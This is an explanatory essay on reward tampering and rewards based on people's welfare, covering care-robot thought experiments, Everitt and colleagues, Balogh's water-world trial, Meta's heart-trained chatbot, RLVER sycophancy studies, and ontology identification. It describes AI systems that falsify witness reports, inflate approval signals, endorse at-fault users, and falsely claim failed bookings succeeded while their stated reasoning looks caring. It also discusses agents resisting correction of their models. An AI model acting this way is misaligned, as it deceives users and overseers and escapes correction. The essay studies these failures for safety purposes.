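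An agent that also uses these observations to choose its actions will choose worse if it corrupts them. If the reward function has its own separate input, the agent can corrupt that input without harming its choices, so it has more incentive to tamper. In the care home, a second camera used only for scoring is therefore a better target than the robot's own, if the robot can reach it.

### Rewarding the whole history, or the belief

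One remedy is to let the reward depend on everything the agent has observed and done:

Rₜ = R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ).

Everitt and colleagues show that some reward of this kind avoids input tampering whenever a deterministic policy can reliably do the task. The reward function can reward the agent for as long as it has followed that policy. On the grid, it would reward only an agent that steps up, moves right and then stops. They concede that this is impractical, because designers who could write down such a policy could program it directly.

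Hibbard's idea leads to the alternative, a belief-based reward:

Rₜ = R(Bₜ; Θᴿ).

Bₜ is the agent's belief state and Θᴿ specifies the reward function. The belief state might be a list of probabilities or the internal activity of a neural network. Observations now affect the reward only by changing what the agent believes. A belief state cannot contain more information than the history that produced it, but it is far shorter and includes everything the agent uses to plan.

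Rewarding the robot's own belief about the person's state gives it another way to tamper. A predictive model, Θᴾᴹ, turns observations into beliefs, and the robot might corrupt this model instead of the camera.

### Scoring plans with the current model

The defence against this depends on which version of the model scores the robot's plans. For each policy π that it could follow, the agent uses its current model to predict its future belief states, applies its current reward function to them and adds up the results:

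V(π) = E[ Σᵢ R(Bᵢ; Θᴿ_now) | B_now, Θᴾᴹ_now, π ].

It then follows the policy with the highest total.

Suppose engineers will retrain the robot's model tonight. The robot can either fetch the nurse or slip mislabelled footage into the training data, so that tomorrow's model will classify every face as calm. After the second plan, tomorrow's model might put the chance of suffering at 0.05. But the robot scores both plans with today's model, which predicts a 0.5 chance that the resident will still be suffering if untreated, and 0.2 if the nurse comes. The robot therefore fetches the nurse. Corrupting tomorrow's model doesn't improve the second plan's score, because that model's estimate isn't part of the calculation.

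Later actions complicate this, because the robot will choose them with whatever model it has by then. Two models may also encode the same belief differently. One might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), and a fixed reward function would then encourage opposite behaviour. An agent that takes changes to its model into account when planning may have an incentive to protect its current model, even from engineers trying to correct it. Everitt and colleagues' other version plans as if its current model would choose all later actions, so it has no incentive to corrupt future models or protect the current one. If the robot's model misjudged people with dementia, its engineers would want this version, because they could retrain it without resistance.

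The result applies to agents that plan in this way. A robot that learns by trial and error is instead trained on the rewards it actually receives. If those rewards came from a model the robot had corrupted, training could reinforce the tampering. Everitt and colleagues leave building and testing practical algorithms based on these principles to later work.

### When the argument holds

The first condition for the agent to have no incentive to change its predictive model is that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A nursing home could easily break this condition by showing the robot's estimates on a screen at the nurses' station. The nurses would respond to the estimates, so the robot might have an incentive to change its model to influence what the nurses do.

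The reward function must also stay fixed, because careful beliefs would not help if the robot could edit the code that turns them into reward. Everitt and colleagues treat editing the reward function as a separate kind of tampering with a similar remedy, in which the agent evaluates future states with its current reward function.

These two conditions remove the incentive to corrupt the model, but they do not ensure that the robot helps anyone. That also requires observations that can reveal the person's state. Training a model to predict future observations gives it an incentive to represent suffering only if suffering affects some observation that could occur. The grid meets this requirement, because the agent starts with a clear view and can remove the fakes. But suppose that sedated residents produced the same sensor readings whether they were in pain or comfortable, both that evening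 and the next morning. A model could then predict every reading perfectly without distinguishing pain from comfort.

Finally, the reward function must interpret the agent's belief states correctly. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent may otherwise find belief states that the reward function misinterprets. They add that if the agent has no incentive to tamper with its model, the relationship between states and beliefs stays stable, so its beliefs can be interpreted "at least in principle".

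### A correct belief and a wrong reward

A small calculation shows how much this last condition requires. Suppose the robot's belief state consists of two numbers, the chance s that the resident is suffering and the chance g that she is grimacing. As before, she grimaces with probability 0.8 if she is suffering and 0.1 if she is not, so in ordinary care

g = 0.1 + 0.7s.

The engineers want the reward to be 1 − s, but nobody has labelled the two numbers. They fit a reward function to examples from ordinary care, and two candidates fit perfectly:

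R₁ = 1 − s

R₂ = 1 − (g − 0.1)/0.7

After treatment, s is 0.2 and g is 0.24, and both functions give 0.8. Suppose the robot can also give a drug that relaxes her face completely without easing the pain. Then s is 0.5 and g is 0. R₁ gives 0.5, but R₂ gives 1.14, which is more than it gives for a resident who is certainly comfortable. If the engineers happened to choose R₂, the robot will prefer the drug to treatment.

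The robot's belief state contains the correct chance that she is suffering, so the robot has not been fooled here. But the reward function uses the other number.

The belief state of a large neural network may contain thousands of unlabelled numbers, and suffering need not correspond to any single one. Hibbard assumed that an algorithm could match a specification to the learned model, and Everitt and colleagues assumed a reward function that interprets beliefs correctly. Both assumptions require someone to work out which numbers, or combinations of numbers, represent suffering.

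### A trial with a falsified witness

An experiment can set this problem aside by supplying the right variables, then test whether the agent still gains by tampering. Balogh reported such a test in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026). The title refers to AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that AI should relate to people as a mother relates to her child. Balogh studies how a network might first learn to care for others, using a simulated world small enough to analyse exactly.

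In this world, when nobody is waiting, someone asks for water with probability 0.5 at each step, and the learner must serve the request within two steps. The water may be clean or poisoned. The learner can give someone water, replace the water, or work on a task of its own for reward. It can also do a faster version of the task, which earns one more point but uses up the time left for helping.

Balogh fixes what counts as harm before any learning begins. Each change in a person's situation gets a grade:

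- 1 if the person who asked receives clean water, or if nothing harmful happens
- 0.2 for a lapse, when a request runs out unserved
- 0 for poisoning

The learner also has a measure that scores each available action. A veto allows only actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, those that score highest. The learner then pursues its own reward among the allowed actions. The trial therefore tests a constraint on the learner's choices rather than a belief-based reward, but in both cases the choice is between judging an action by what a witness reports and judging it by the person's state.

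The measure has to look ahead. With poisoned water and two steps left, continuing to work does no immediate harm, but one step later the learner can only poison the person or let the request lapse. Looking ahead lowers the grade for working from 1 to 0.2, so replacing the water is the only action the veto allows.

Some harm is unavoidable, because a simulation may start with poisoned water and one step left. With four people, 8 of the 34 basic starting situations are like this. Balogh's harm rate counts each lapse or poisoning once, discounts later events by 0.95 per step, and multiplies the total by 1 − 0.95. Even a perfect helper would therefore score 0.05 × 8/34, or about 0.012.

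For the trial, Balogh added an action called "hide". It gives the same reward as the fast task and, like ordinary work, leaves the person waiting, but it also falsifies what the witness observes. In the first variant, the witness always reports "fine" after the learner hides, although the person's state remains visible. In the second, the person who asked disappears from view with one step left, and nobody observes the lapse that follows.

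One learner trained its measure on the witness's reports. It came to grade hiding at 1.00 and hid on almost every step. Someone was waiting about half the time. Its real harm was 0.264 per step, 22 times the unavoidable level, while its reported harm was 0.000. In the second variant, unobserved lapses accounted for 0.240 of its real harm per step.

The other learner based its measure on the person's state. From the first example it observed, it graded hiding at 0.20 wherever hiding would deprive someone of their water. Its real harm was 0.012, the unavoidable level, and it had no hidden lapses. It could still hide when this harmed nobody.

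The order of training made no difference. The report-trained learner went wrong whether hiding was available from the start or only after training, and the state-based learner avoided harmful hiding in both cases. Balogh had expected the order to matter because a learner with a settled measure might resist an action introduced later.

### Why the state-based learner resists

In the first variant, the report is false, but the learner can still observe that the person has received no water, and its grades depend on that.

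The second variant hides the person as well, so the learner cannot observe the lapse. The list of harms counts a request that disappears without relief as a lapse, whether or not anyone recorded one. Hiding therefore gets a grade of 0.20 and the veto blocks it, so Balogh did not need to prohibit hiding separately.

A similar rule for the care robot would be to assume that a resident who stops complaining without being treated is still in pain. Such a rule works well in the water world because thirst there never passes by itself. But pain sometimes does, so a robot that followed the rule strictly might call for medicine the resident no longer needed.

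The two learners differed in how they got their grades as well as in their source of evidence. The report-trained one learned its grades from labels, while the state-based one calculated them by looking ahead, using a model of the ordinary actions that Balogh had supplied. Balogh attributes the result to the choice between reports and states. This explanation is plausible, since a look-ahead calculation that relied on the same false labels would also approve of hiding, but the trial did not vary the two differences separately.

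Another of Balogh's results shows how much false reporting a measure can absorb. Suppose a fraction f of the training signal comes from a source that always reports "fine", which counts as 1, and the rest from the true grade ℓ. The learned grade settles at

(1 − f)ℓ + f.

For a lapse, ℓ is 0.2, and the learned grade reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375. For poisoning, ℓ is 0 and f must reach 0.5. A trained network matched both thresholds to within 0.003. Designers could therefore combine a state-based measure with some less reliable reports and have some room for error, as long as they knew the correct grades for the rest.

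### What Balogh supplied by hand

Balogh gave the state-based learner the information that would be hardest to obtain in a nursing home. Its description of the world includes whether someone needs help, how much time is left and whether the water is safe. The list of harms is fixed in advance, and the learner starts with a correct model of what the ordinary actions do. It never has to infer from a face or a sentence that someone is thirsty. Balogh leaves that inference to later work and treats as open whether a large model forms such a description internally.

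Even in this small world, an incomplete description can make the measure unsafe. In one extension, two people can ask for water at the same time, but the learner's description includes only one of them. With two steps left, working for one more step is harmless if one person is waiting, but leaves time to serve only one of them if two are. The old measure grades both situations the same because their descriptions are identical. With four people, the old measure permitted 96 combinations of situation and action that an exact calculation rules out.

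The method also cannot handle faked relief. In the trial, the learner could hide a person who was still thirsty, but it could not fake the arrival of clean water, the event that counts as relief. Balogh acknowledges that an observer could not detect such a fake, and suggests that the person's own thanks would then have to serve as evidence of relief.

Pain relief for the resident is harder to verify than the delivery of a glass of water. A camera can show that she swallowed a pill but not whether it eased her pain, and she may be unable to tell anyone whether it did.

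## Language models trained on users' inferred feelings

Balogh's learner started with a description of each person's state, but a chatbot gets little information beyond what the user types. Its developers rarely find out whether a conversation helped. Several teams have nevertheless trained language models to make users feel better, using rewards based on the conversation rather than on a network's internal activations. Their systems are far larger than Balogh's water world, and one of them served real users.

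### Predicted hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and leave a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to get more hearts. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who leave them tend to come back. A 10-percentage-point increase in hearts' share of a new user's first-day activity was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

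Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so Meta built a reward model, P[Love], to predict how likely a reply is to get one. Its input is up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, and the chatbot's reply. Meta trained it on a million examples, oversampling replies with hearts so that they made up a tenth of the data.

P[Love] predicted hearts well. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores.

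Meta then trained three versions of a chatbot using reward models for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
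| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Han and colleagues report drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score has no natural zero. The difference between two scores is easier to interpret. Under the formula used to train such scores, if two replies differ by d, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, so annotators would prefer the baseline's reply roughly 56% of the time.

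The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The trained versions tended to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, and in Meta's data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The aggressive version sometimes answered gibberish with one goodbye after another. When one user said their day was going badly, the baseline's reply and one that scored higher for hearts both offered to talk about it. The baseline's reply ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring one ended with encouragement and a list of resources.

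The problem here is mostly that the target was wrong. Compared with the baseline, the average predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, and actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The gaps between the predicted and actual increases are within the live test's margin of error, so P[Love] was about right. Users left more hearts on replies that were, on average, less helpful.

The goodbyes to gibberish may be an exception. Normally a satisfied user ends the conversation, the chatbot says goodbye, and the user leaves a heart. A chatbot that says goodbye unprompted produces a sign of satisfaction without satisfying the user, much as the care robot did when it smoothed the resident's face. If those users left no hearts, the chatbot had fooled the reward model, but Han and colleagues don't report how many hearts those users left. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for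 helpfulness. In their training, each reward model scored its own set of prompts, so an unhelpful goodbye could earn the full reward for hearts.

### A simulated feeling as the reward

In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent trained a fairly small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give emotional support, using simulated users instead of real ones. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) introduced these simulated users to test chatbots. A language model plays a character with a personality, a troubling event to talk about, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. The description of the character also specifies which kinds of reply will raise or lower the character's mood.

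After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator goes through two steps:

1. It works out how the character would feel about the reply, writes down the character's thoughts and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
2. It writes the character's next message to fit the new score.

The conversation stops at a turn limit, or earlier if the score falls to zero. The reward for the whole conversation is

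r = e_T / 100,

where e_T is the final emotion score. Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from written reasoning about the character. Someone can check that the reasoning fits the description, but there is no person whose feelings the score could match or miss.

Training raised the model's score on a benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model praised users more and responded more often to feelings they had not stated, but still rarely gave advice. Its math results hardly changed. The benchmark uses the same simulator as the training, with new characters, so the higher score shows that the model learned to score well with this simulator beyond the characters it trained on. It is not independent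 evidence that the model helps people.

A care robot can fool its estimator because the resident's pain exists whether or not the estimator detects it. In RLVER, the score is the character's feeling by definition, so it can't be a false reading. But a reply can still earn a higher reward without helping the character, because the target itself is wrong. Suppose a character has been cruel to her sister and secretly wants to hear that she did nothing wrong. A reply that tells her so will raise her score, and the score will be correct, but the reply does nothing to repair things with her sister.

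The original simulator often reacted well to general encouragement, even when a reply missed the character's hidden intention. Wang and colleagues built a stricter one that responded positively to 33% of supportive replies instead of 52%. Even when tested with the stricter simulator, the best model trained with it scored 44.7, while the model trained with the original scored 59.6. They suggest that the stricter simulator gave the model too little positive feedback to learn from.

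S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) audited RLVER in *Can You Break RLVER?* by testing the trained models on less cooperative simulated users, who manipulated the chatbot, escalated the conflict or demanded unconditional validation. One trained model scored 0.963 with these users, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. Training had made the model better at improving the simulated user's feelings, but a separate measure of how well each model tracked the user's emotional state showed no significant difference (p = 0.65).

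The trained model did detect users' hidden intentions 47% more often, so it had learned something about users. S K and colleagues caution that their measure covers only a model's behaviour with this family of simulators and is not evidence about its internal understanding. Still, a policy can apparently become much better at pleasing people without much improvement in telling how they feel.

*Echo-N1*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), describes a companion chatbot whose reward depends on an inference about the user. The developers worried that human judges would reward replies they would like to receive themselves, even though a reply that an outgoing user enjoys may seem intrusive to a reserved one. They had a language model infer each user's personality and preferences from the conversation and write replies of varying quality for that user. The conversation's original annotators checked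 the results, which became training data for an empathy reward model.

A second reward model judged whether a reply seemed to come from a human. When the developers trained it on replies without their context, the chatbot learned to fool it with replies that sounded human but didn't fit the conversation. The developers fixed this by training the reward model on whole conversations, including some with deliberately mismatched messages. Better evidence of this kind would not fix the empathy reward if users preferred replies that were bad for them.

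### Users who want to hear that they did nothing wrong

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) measured how such preferences affect a trained model. The experiment used RLVER's simulated users, some of whom privately want validation. Of the 500 training characters, 66 want to hear that they were not at fault and 57 want praise for what they did. Together they make up the 24.6% that the paper reports as validation-seeking. The policy is not told which users these are.

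Zhang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model repeatedly, changing only this share, which they set to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had found half of the posters at fault. Two language models from different families judged each reply. A reply counted as an endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named nothing they had done wrong. On a sample of replies where two human annotators agreed, the judges gave the same answer at least 96% of the time.

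Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters, and training without validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the endorsement rate by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other. At RLVER's mix, that is a rise of about 8 to 11 points.

Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Some versions of the posts ended with a request to tell the poster directly if they were in the wrong. In the runs with RLVER's mix or more validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points with the request and 13 points without it. The request prevented an estimated 13% of the rise, with a margin of error from −18% to 34%. It was a weak safeguard even before training, when it lowered the model's endorsement by less than 4 points.

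Training could have had this effect in two ways. The model might have become worse at telling who was at fault, or it might have told them apart as well as before and endorsed more people anyway. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can separate the two. Let H be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses and F the share of at-fault posters. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

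d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

A higher d′ means that the model treats the two groups more differently, and a lower c means that it endorses people more readily. For the untrained model, H was 0.61 and F was 0.34, so d′ was about 0.69 and c about 0.07. According to the first judge, raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Applied to the untrained model's rates, those changes would give an H of about 0.79 and an F of about 0.50. The model would treat the two groups slightly more differently than before, but it would endorse about half of the people at fault.

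Such a model's replies already reflect who was at fault, so teaching it to recognise fault would not address the problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing how readily the model endorses people, for example by including more simulated users who reward it for challenging them. They also tried penalising endorsement directly, but the effect varied between training runs.

### A reward that does not know the user's goal

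The emotion score is an obvious possible cause, since the simulator calculates it using the user's hidden goal. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a language model's rating of the whole conversation from 1 to 10. This model was not given the user's goal or the emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. They then compared training in which half the users were validation-seekers with training in which none were. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the difference in endorsement was 13 points with the new rating and 17 points with the emotion score.

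The rating model could still read the users' messages, and its ratings correlated at 0.76 with the emotion score. Users write warmer replies after hearing what they wanted to hear, which makes the conversation look successful. When a welfare estimator learns from people's reactions, the people who are easiest to please can shape the reward, even if the estimator has no information about what they want.

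Two other checks support the conclusion that the mix of users was the cause. Runs with more validation-seekers had also moved further from the original model, but when Zhang and colleagues compared runs at equal distances from it, those with a larger share of validation-seekers still showed more endorsement. Endorsement also rose with that share when scored by a third, more lenient judge from another model family, though by only 1.1 points per 10-point increase in the share for posters who asked for honesty.

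Models released by other teams show a similar pattern. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models trained for empathy endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did. The largest increase was in Kardia-R1, from 30% to 64%. Zhang and colleagues had predicted the effect in two models, but only one of those models clearly showed it. Each released model differs from its original in several ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the mix of users.

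The main experiment is also limited because it used simulated users and mostly one language model, and because it measured endorsement rather than welfare. A Reddit vote shows what readers thought of someone's conduct, but nobody followed up with the posters to see whether a franker reply would have helped them more.

### Pleasing everyone or singling out the vulnerable

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. A few of them gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when these users made up 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

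The two results fit together if one asks how well a policy can tell its users apart. Suppose that endorsing a person gains reward a if they want validation and loses reward b if they don't. Let p be the probability, given the conversation so far, that this person wants validation. Endorsement pays on average when

p > b / (a + b).

In the therapy setting, each user's background contained clues, such as a description of the user as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. These clues could bring p close to 1 for vulnerable users and close to 0 for everyone else, so the best policy treated the two groups differently. RLVER's users provide few clues. A classifier that tried to identify validation-seekers from their opening message was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For most users, p therefore stays near the overall share of validation-seekers. If that share is one quarter,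 endorsing everyone raises expected reward as long as a is more than three times b.

That condition is easy to meet if other users hardly mind being endorsed. During Zhang and colleagues' training, endorsement also rose from 71% to 92% among simulated users who wanted to reflect on or analyse what had happened. The model rarely challenged these users, so it had few chances to be rewarded for doing so.

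Zhang and colleagues could switch between the two patterns by stating each user's goal during training. The model then endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than before training, but its endorsements followed fault no more closely than the original model's. Stating users' goals changed who received false reassurance, but the model was still rewarded for giving it to anyone who wanted it.

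The experiments by Williams and colleagues contain both kinds of failure. The vulnerable users of the therapy chatbot read its whole reply and approved of it, so their approval was the wrong target. In another setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It fooled the user who rated it, much like the software assistant that hid its error messages in Lang and colleagues' example.

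Williams and colleagues also tried to fix the training by having a second language model remove conversations with harmful replies from the data. The booking chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. For the therapy chatbot, they mixed in examples from standard safety training, but this helped little even when such examples made up three quarters of the data.

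### Tests that missed the change

A developer who ran standard tests on these models would probably have noticed nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues tested for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The scores were often close to the original model's, and they did not differ from it when only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users were vulnerable. The tests don't contain the clues that bring out the harmful replies. Adding safety training even improved the scores of models that still gave vulnerable users harmful encouragement.

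Zhang and colleagues had a similar experience. The change in their trained Qwen models became visible only when they separated posters by fault. The models' endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points, but their scores on a sycophancy test stayed within about 4 points of the original model's. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the original scored 50.3 and the trained models scored between 48 and 58, with a ranking that did not reflect their mix of users. Another benchmark's validation measure tracks emotional warmth, so it counts a warm reply even when the reply tells the poster what they did wrong.

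The models' written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. Williams and colleagues asked the therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. When it went on to encourage something harmful, the reasoning almost always appealed to the user's own well-being, so an overseer looking for stated concern about the user would have found it.

### Rewarding how people fare later

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Immediate approval works as a reward for a summary or code, because the user can soon tell whether it is good, but advice about a relationship or a hard decision may be useful because the user doesn't want to hear it. They cite evidence that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that their well-being does not improve as a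 result.

Well-being here means how far a conversation supports a person's life over the longer term, not their mood at that moment. The two can conflict even when the feeling is intense. A woman in labour, for example, can be in great pain and also very happy. A reward for less pain and a reward for greater well-being could therefore favour different actions.

Users would choose between three roles: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, and a coach that challenges them. This choice is part of the answer to the objection that a company would be imposing its own idea of a good life. Users could also override the model, which would have to explain briefly why it disagreed. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

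Another objection is that companies could get the same result by changing the product instead of the training. Anderson and colleagues reply that training a model for approval would keep counteracting such changes. Requests for honesty failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which gives this reply some support, although detailed instructions for a coach might work better than one sentence from a user. Offering a choice of roles also has a weakness, because someone who wants to hear that they did nothing wrong has little reason to choose the coach.

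To train such a mode, a company would have to find out what happened to users after the conversation. Anderson and colleagues propose asking willing users days or weeks later whether they regret a decision, whether they have made progress towards a goal and how their relationships are going. Larger studies could add established questionnaires on flourishing and life satisfaction, though whether those are valid is a separate question. Critics object that the data would be noisy and that collecting it would invade people's privacy. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call for collecting as little data as possible. They add that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody checks engagement against later outcomes.

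The answers arrive long after the replies that may have caused them. Consider a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting reply may be reasonable on its own, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to turn later outcomes into a reward, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from agreement.
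- Train a model to predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, and use its predictions to guide training.
- Collect the actual outcomes and prefer whole conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity.

Scoring features of replies would again reward signs, and a policy might learn to produce them without the benefit. A model that predicts outcomes is a welfare estimator, which a policy could fool if its prediction were the reward. Anderson and colleagues mention a technique that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. In its simplest form, the policy receives a bonus after each turn equal to the change in the predicted outcome. Write Φ₀ for the prediction before the first reply and Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on for the later ones. At the end, the prediction drops to zero and the policy receives the actual outcome in its place. For a conversation with two replies before this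 last step, the bonuses add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (0 − Φ₂) = −Φ₀.

No reply can change Φ₀, so a reply that merely inflates the prediction gains a bonus at first and loses it at the end. The predictions can speed up learning, but only the outcome determines which policy is best. This protection requires actual outcomes. If many users never answer the follow-up and the company fills the gaps with predictions, the policy can again gain reward by inflating those predictions. The technique also can't correct a badly chosen outcome.

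Life satisfaction depends on many things besides a chatbot, so a company would need to randomly assign people to different versions, as Meta did in its live test. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one tenth of a standard deviation. The test would show which version was better on average, but not which replies caused the difference.

A chatbot can also influence users' later reports. If it had encouraged someone to leave a job, it could reduce their regret by helping them find a better one, or by persuading them that they had been right to leave. Someone who has left a job can't check how life would have gone if they had stayed, whereas buyers in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment could check a television's features once they owned it.

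## Finding the variable for suffering in a learned model of the world

A machine that predicts people well may have to represent how they feel. If its model of the world contained a variable for how much a person is suffering, designers could compute the reward from that variable instead of from facial expressions, heart measurements or follow-up questionnaires. Hibbard, and later Everitt and colleagues, assumed that someone could find the right variable. Much of the writing on how to find such a variable uses diamonds as its example.

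A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world. A weather model's ontology includes pressure and humidity but not picnics. Ontology identification means finding the part of a learned model's ontology that corresponds to a concept people care about.

### Goals that lose their object

An agent's goal can lose its meaning when the agent changes its model of the world. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose an agent's task is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its designers defined the goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't represent atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model, and the agent can't plan until the goal is translated.

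An agent whose goal concerns only its own sensory inputs never has such a crisis, because the inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this solution because the agent may manipulate its inputs, and he instead proposed translating the new ontology into the old one. Let U be a utility function that scores the states of the old ontology, and let φ map each state of the new ontology to a probability distribution over old states. Applying φ and then U, written U∘φ, scores the new states.

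To choose φ, he searched for a pair of maps between the two models, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. If a state is translated into the other model, the effect of an action is predicted there, and the result is translated back, it should nearly match the original model's own prediction. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensory data.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right end, but then learns that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. In the best of ten runs, the search mapped the ends to the ends, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end. The search split the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third places. If the goal had been the second place from the left,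 the same map would have given the middle place about half credit, and neither model contains anything that could settle whether that was right.

De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also worked partly because the agent in the example can see when it has reached an end of the corridor. Suffering is often more like the middle of the corridor, where different states look the same.

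### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, used the same example and scored an agent by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time.

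*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains why even this goal is hard to state. We may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of or how the agent's model represents them. The article illustrates the second difficulty with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory data. The program that predicts best might contain a model of every atom in the world, but in an unknown format. Designers can interpret only the program's output, such as the next picture from a webcam, so they could make AIXI seek pictures of diamonds rather than actual diamonds.

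Designers might try to avoid this by allowing only models built from the atoms of nineteenth-century physics. Each carbon atom in the model has the label 6 and a list of the atoms it is bonded to, so a short program can count the diamonds. But the real world follows quantum physics, so the simplest atomic model that fits the agent's data would be an enormous computer, made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imaginary world around that computer and ignore diamonds in the real world.

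A person collecting diamonds who learned about protons would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six of them, plus its electrons, and go on collecting. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. An agent would need it long before discovering new physics. A realistic agent uses several levels of description, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and it might just find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A care robot's model could change this way during routine retraining.

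Rebinding can also raise questions that we can't answer with physics. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Whether it should count as carbon depends on what the agent's designers wanted diamonds for.

A fuller copy of the article on the forum LessWrong, *ontology identification*, considers three ways of finding diamonds in a model that designers can partly read:

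- Search for the right structure, in which one thing is joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron.
- Search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds.
- Ask the programmers when several candidates fit.

None of these approaches transfers easily to suffering, which has no known blueprint to search for. Searching for causes is more promising, but a grimace in a picture has a long chain of causes. A fall last winter damaged a hip, the inflamed hip caused pain, the pain triggered nerve signals, and the signals moved the facial muscles that produced the grimace. "The cause of grimaces" describes every link in this chain. The robot could ask its designers which link they meant, but the links are unlabeled, so the designers would first have to work out what each one represents.

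### Suffering split, merged or missing

A learned model might have separate variables for the intensity of the resident's pain, how unpleasant she finds it, how frightened she is and how long it has lasted. Someone would then have to decide how to combine them. Suppose one treatment would leave her with a pain level of 6 and a fear level of 1, and another, in an unfamiliar ward, would leave her with 3 and 5. If each point of fear counts as much as w points of pain, the totals are 6 + w and 3 + 5w, and the ward is better only if w is below 0.75. The model can correctly predict her pain and fear under both treatments without containing w. If pain and fear always rose together in the designers' labelled examples, the designers couldn't work out w from those either.

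The model might instead merge suffering and visible distress into a single variable, if one rarely occurred without the other in its training data. Designers could read that variable perfectly and still not learn whether a quiet resident was in pain.

Or the model might have no single variable for suffering. A detailed enough simulation of her nerves and muscles would predict every flinch, but no one number in it would represent how she felt. Her suffering would be some function of millions of variables, and finding it would require knowing which function.

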